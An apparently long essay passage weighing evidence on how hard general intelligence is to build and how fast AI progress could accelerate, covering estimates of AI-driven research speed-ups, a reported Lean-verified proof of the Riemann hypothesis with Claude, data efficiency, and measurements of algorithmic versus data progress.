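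Doubling the rate of progress requires far more than doubling the speed of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the calculation:

1. AI capabilities depend on training computation as well as algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share in it, she uses a range of 2 to 3.
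2. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas, so the figure today may be about 10.

It would be as if everyone at Anthropic had ten working days for each day that passed outside. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, says the true figure could be much higher or lower. Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar speed-up of about 12 times. This agreement lends her estimate some support, though people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. Her calculation treats labour and computing power as equally important, so doubling the pace of algorithmic progress again would take four times as much labour, and more as ideas became harder to find.

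The AI Futures Project drew the most dramatic conclusion. Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's figures that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, a speedup that came five months earlier than in their scenario *AI 2027*. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speedup this large less than a 4% chance by November 2026. When they kept only the model runs that matched the new estimate, the median date for an AI that does research better than the best human teams was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

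They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, so they evidently think the two milestones could be less than a year apart. This forecast depends heavily on a single report and on a model that had just been badly wrong, having given the observed result less than a 4% chance. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason and reached no firm conclusion. The model's structure may be wrong, and in that case choosing the runs that best match the result won't necessarily fix its predictions.

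Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people could draw from the assessment. One is that AI will soon do all of AI research, for which he thinks the evidence is strong. The other is that progress will then keep accelerating with a fixed amount of computing power, which depends on three links:

- **From better AI to more research labour.** About two years' worth of progress on the index produced much more labour than Davidson had expected, so he now thinks this link is much stronger.
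- **From more labour to more effective research.** Progress doubled without faster growth in training computation, which counts against the most extreme version of the bottleneck. It doesn't test the version he finds more plausible, in which computing power limits the speed-up to several times today's pace.
- **From more effective research to better AI.** Some of the acceleration in late 2025 probably had other causes than AI, which may mean that improvements were easier to find than people thought. He raises his estimate of this link a little.

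METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks arising in the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Davidson now considers an intelligence explosion more likely than before, but writes that "it could still go either way".

His caution is reasonable, because progress can accelerate for a while even if r is below 1. As long as people do part of the research, AI can speed it up by taking over more of their work. That source of acceleration ends when no human work is left. If r is above 1, progress should then keep accelerating on the same chips. If r is below 1, it will start to slow down, although from a much faster pace than people could have reached alone.

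## What has the building of modern AI systems shown?

Engineers' attempts to build AI are more direct evidence of how hard general intelligence is to produce than the history of life is. Modern attempts began in 2012 with AlexNet, a neural network that was far better than earlier programs at recognising objects in photographs. One of its creators, Ilya Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and he expects another age of research from 2026.

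Moravec's emphasis on computing power has held up well, though he was decades too early. Engineers also needed ideas that nobody had in 1976, as McCarthy had suspected.

### The training recipe

A language model begins as a network whose adjustable numbers are set at random. Its developers split a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives an error of 1 bit, and a probability of 1 in 1,024 gives an error of 10 bits. Gradient descent then changes each adjustable number slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and the process repeats over trillions of tokens. Developers call this stage pre-training.

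The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems or programs that must pass a test, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes that a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, and that the method works only if the model already has some chance of success. A thousand attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one success if the model solves the problem once in a thousand tries, but only a one-in-a-million chance if it solves the problem once in a billion tries.

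Reinforcement learning that started from random weights would therefore be much like searching the panel of switches with a single lamp, because the model would almost never earn a reward. Pre-training on human text brings the model close enough to a solution that it sometimes earns one.

The recipe can be described briefly. Ryan Greenblatt's imagined 30-page guide to how language models work would take up about 90 kilobytes, at 3,000 characters a page. Patel estimates that leading models have roughly five trillion adjustable numbers, which fill terabytes, and are trained on tens or hundreds of trillions of tokens. Even ten trillion tokens, at four characters each, would take up 40 terabytes, more than 400 million times the length of the guide. The guide would leave out a great deal, including the software libraries and chip designs that make large training runs possible, much as the genome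 leaves out the chemistry of the cell.

### What the systems have achieved

The most striking results are in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero, and it helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

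The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked the proof. Two of these programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the six months of rapid progress that preceded the proof. In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the first fairly famous problem resolved by such a system. In September, the company solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and, like the Riemann hypothesis, carries a million-dollar prize. In October, it released hundreds of results at once.

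Recalling human text can't fully explain these proofs, since no text contained them. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need a new type of mathematics or a new link between distant areas. Mathematicians can't yet tell whether Alpöge's proof contains such an idea. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that one number theorist thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

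Torres cites a Quanta Magazine account that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts. According to the same account, most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

### Is this general intelligence?

What modern AI systems have shown about general intelligence depends partly on how it is defined. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define AGI mainly as a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above the human level. They find that differing definitions explain only some of the disagreement about AGI, because people in the same organisation with the same data still reach very different conclusions. Leading tests often become too easy within two years, so high scores don't settle the disagreement. Language models drafted most of the study under human direction.

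Williams suggests that skill at mathematics may not extend far beyond abstract fields, so AI could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who expects the methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. Both could be right, because a computer can check a proof but nobody has an automatic test for a good wedding.

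Completing long projects independently is a harder standard. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argued in 2025 that language models were not yet general intelligence because they could not found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. Very few people could do that alone, so it is a demanding test for "human-level" AI. But his broader point is that groups of people run large projects without outside intelligence to keep them on track. Alpöge guided the most ambitious AI project in mathematics for months, which suggests that it still needed outside help. Sarma and colleagues propose AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own as a more modest milestone. They say that reaching it would be a reason to revise forecasts that put AGI far off.

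Current systems also need far more data than people do. Patel estimates that someone who hears or reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens before adulthood. Leading models train on at least 50,000 times as many. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving cars have needed thousands of times more data, even counting the teenager's previous 16 years as practice.

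*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that it is mostly unfair to compare how much data people and neural networks need to learn a task. A teenager who starts to drive already knows a great deal about objects, movement and other people, and evolution may have supplied some of that knowledge. A network that starts from random numbers has to learn all of it along with the task. One commenter points out that people learn less impressively when a task gives them no familiar clues.

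Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold anything like a trained network, so most human learning must happen during life. Sight and hearing may bring a person's total to tens of billions of tokens or more, but he points out that blind and deaf people are just as intelligent with much less data. He also notes that a trained model still needs material from hundreds of experts to learn one more skill, such as polishing a Word document, while an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors.

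Larger models learn more from the same data, and the brain has perhaps twenty times as many connections as a leading model has adjustable numbers. But Patel calculates that size alone can't close the gap in how much data they need. In the standard formula for a model's error, one part depends on the model's size and another on the amount of data. Making the model infinitely large would remove only the first part, so it would still need about a tenth as much data to reach the same error.

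Byrnes proposes a fairer comparison in the discussion of the essay. A general learning algorithm could be given the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, and then practise driving for 30 hours. He says that no existing algorithm would become a competent driver this way, and that if one could, companies would have chosen this much easier route. The essay's author thinks that, with roughly two years of varied driving, a much larger version of an existing method would have about a 60% chance of learning to drive as well as a person, but agrees that a few ideas are still missing, especially for learning that carries over to new situations.

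So the gap is smaller than the raw token counts suggest, but it still exists. It shows up most clearly at work, where people learn as they go. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, observes that AI companies teach their models to use web browsers and spreadsheets in advance. He argues that this would waste effort if AI that learns as people do were close. In 2026 he accepted that the inefficiency may not matter much commercially, because a company pays for the training once and can use it in billions of sessions. The companies also hope that AI researchers will solve the problem for them.

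### How hard does the problem look now?

Much of the improvement in language models came from using the same simple method on a larger scale. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimated how much of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering many subjects, came from training computation, improvements shared by all developers, the developer's own methods and everything else.

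Computation accounted for 80 to 90% of the best models' performance. The computation behind the top model grew about 5,000-fold during the period, while the shared improvements were equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in computation. In this analysis, ten times the computation multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. The growth in computation alone would therefore raise a score from 10% to about 67%, while the shared improvements alone would raise it to about 18%.

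Developers could see that larger models were better long before any model was good, so they knew which direction to pursue. This is evidence of a fairly smooth path. If workable algorithms were so rare that engineers could find one only by copying the brain in detail, a network that looks very little like the cortex should not have got this far. The strongest forms of Hard Intelligence, in which workable algorithms are extremely hard for engineers to find too, now look much less likely.

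Nobody can rule out that language models will stop short of general intelligence and that the missing piece is the hard one, because their data efficiency and their ability to complete long projects are still in dispute. But the missing piece has to be much smaller than it seemed in 2012, when a sceptic could reasonably have included language, programming and mathematical research in it.

### What the models owe to human text

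Language models learned from text written by people whose intelligence had already evolved. If Hard Intelligence were true and Earth were the one planet in 10^1000 where evolution produced intelligence, people would still write books, and engineers could still train a network to predict their text. If the network then learned to reason, this would show that intelligence is easy to copy from its products, but almost nothing about how hard it was to produce the first time. The success of language models is therefore much better evidence that engineers can build AI than that evolution could easily have produced us.

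The training text could have helped enormously. Engineers with Grok 4's computing budget would need about 3,400 bits of the right knowledge to overcome odds of 1 in 10^1000. Ten trillion tokens contain trillions of bits, many of them about how people reason, plan and correct their mistakes. Text doesn't describe the brain's learning algorithm, but the models may not need it if they can learn its results directly.

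Language models learn from a culture that people created, and have never had to create one themselves. People learn from culture too, so it would be odd to forbid machines from doing so. But a system that became generally competent without any human text, demonstrations or expert feedback would be far stronger evidence that intelligence is easy to find from scratch.

The dependence on human text is a bigger problem for progress beyond the human level, since no superhuman minds have left text to learn from. Reinforcement learning can partly replace human text where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics. Other work may need new data from the real world. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that companies would need years or decades to collect millions of examples from every job. The author was not convinced that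 any of the data bottlenecks considered would stop progress from accelerating, but expects data to slow an intelligence explosion down.

### A few large ideas or many small ones?

If a few ideas account for most of the progress in AI, general intelligence is more likely to have a compact core. Researchers have tried to find out whether they do by measuring how much less computation it takes to reach the same result as methods improve.

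In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain in training efficiency each year. The estimate is very uncertain, since their range of 2 to 22 months corresponds to yearly gains of anywhere from 64-fold to 1.5-fold.

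Gundlach and colleagues found that two changes, rather than a constant supply of new ideas, could explain most of this steady progress. They trained small transformers and small LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The LSTMs needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformers to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If that trend holds up to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the transformer's advantage grows to about 350 times. A better balance between a model's size and its training data added a factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted added a factor of only 2.6.

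On a logarithmic scale, the two large changes make up 88% of the total. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has been more "punctuated" than smooth exponential trends suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare design changes. Their conclusion depends on a long extrapolation, because their largest network had only 29 million adjustable numbers. Their experiments also leave out innovations after 2023 and those involving training data.

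Their result also shows how algorithms can appear to keep improving after new ideas have stopped. If a transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows with scale, a company that only builds larger transformers each year will seem to have better algorithms when its models are compared with LSTMs. In one example, the measured gain is 63% a year against LSTMs and zero against ordinary transformers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also considers whether the rate of progress depends on scale, but has too little data to test this.

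In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes uses this finding to argue that the eight-month figure is mostly a product of the method. He thinks that improvements to the learning algorithm since the transformer, apart from the better balance of size and data, have made training at most about ten times as efficient since 2018. He puts the rest of the progress into other categories:

- Changes that let models handle much longer texts, which he considers important but can't quantify.
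- Software tuned to particular chips. This takes constant work, but its benefits have a ceiling because nobody can use more than 100% of a chip.
- Better data, including examples from paid experts and text produced by stronger models.
- Additions such as reinforcement learning and the ability to process images, which give models new abilities and don't simply save computation.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that this counts some gains twice. For example, when a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity it can use might fall from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then restore the share to 60%, the company could record a 1.5-fold improvement in algorithms and also count all the new chips as extra computation.

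Data may matter more than either the network or the training method. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of model design and text, using one published design and one public text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data made training 12 times as efficient, while the newer model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. Most of the improvement in data came from collecting more web pages and filtering them better.

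The two changes together gave about a 15-fold gain by their yearly figures, although multiplying the separate gains would give 44. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap, with a combined gain of 7.9-fold compared with 21.7 from multiplying the separate gains. Multiplying the separate gains from a long list of innovations can therefore greatly exaggerate their total effect.

Patel and Han's largest training runs used 10^19 FLOP, a fifty-millionth of the compute used to train Grok 4. They point out that a small model has little room for useless text, so careful filtering may help it more than it would help a large one. They also think measuring efficiency understates the value of better designs, many of which mattered because they kept very large training runs from breaking down.

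Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, calls it misleading to label everything except computation "algorithmic progress". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also calls the term a bit of a misnomer. The estimates in this table differ largely because they count different things:

| Source | What it counts | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | The learning algorithm, after the transformer | About 1.3 times |
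| Patel and Han | Data and model design, in small models | 1.6 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Algorithms from 2012 to 2023, compared with LSTMs | 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training from 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 times |
| Mertens and colleagues | Improvements shared by all developers, late 2022 to early 2025 | About 3.5 times |
| MIRI | Everything that helps to match an existing ability, 2023 to 2025 | 16 or 60 times |

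The evidence for a compact learning method is fairly good, but it doesn't refute Hanson's view that powerful minds need a great many separate pieces. Many of those pieces seem to be in the data. A company that pays hundreds of experts to produce examples for each skill is accumulating knowledge bit by bit, much as Hanson described, even if the network that learns from the examples is simple. Mertens and colleagues also found that models from the same developer can differ about 40-fold in computational efficiency, after adjusting for release date. They can't say exactly why, so a lot of minor know-how could be behind the difference.

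Byrnes still thinks the record modestly supports a sudden takeoff. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds that ideas whose benefits grow with scale could support arguments for or against a software intelligence explosion, depending on other assumptions.

### Steady gains and sudden results

The gradual improvement of language models included some jumps. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training computation would have. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training computation grows about fivefold a year, so this one change was equivalent to some 17 months of that growth. But the change didn't happen in a single day, and the improvement requires much more computation to answer each question.

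The proof of the Riemann hypothesis looks much more sudden. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis and had instead found a related result. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier. The proof appeared three months later. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and experienced forecasters had given only a 10% chance that another of the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved by the end of the year. Yudkowsky says that forecasters still expected a proof in 2035 one week before Alpöge released his.

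Gradual gains in ability can produce sudden results. A proof with a thousand steps, for example, fails if any step is wrong. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing it. At 99.9% the chance is 37%, and at 99.99% it is 90%. The accuracy on each step improves only slightly, while the chance of a complete proof rises from almost zero to 90%. Real systems can check and repair their work, which makes the numbers less extreme, but any task that counts only when it is finished can show this pattern.

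Other abilities that matter for takeoff could arrive the same way. An AI that can almost run a research project may save its owners little work, but a slightly more reliable one may save them nearly all of it. Steadily rising scores are therefore weak evidence that the effects of AI will also grow steadily.

But a hard takeoff would have to cross several such thresholds within months. Between 2022 and 2025, the best language models improved mainly because their developers used thousands of times more computation, which took years of building and spending. The large gains that came without bigger computers, such as the change to reasoning models, were each worth a year or two of ordinary progress. To produce a hard takeoff on existing chips, AI researchers would have to find several gains of that size in quick succession, or one much larger gain.
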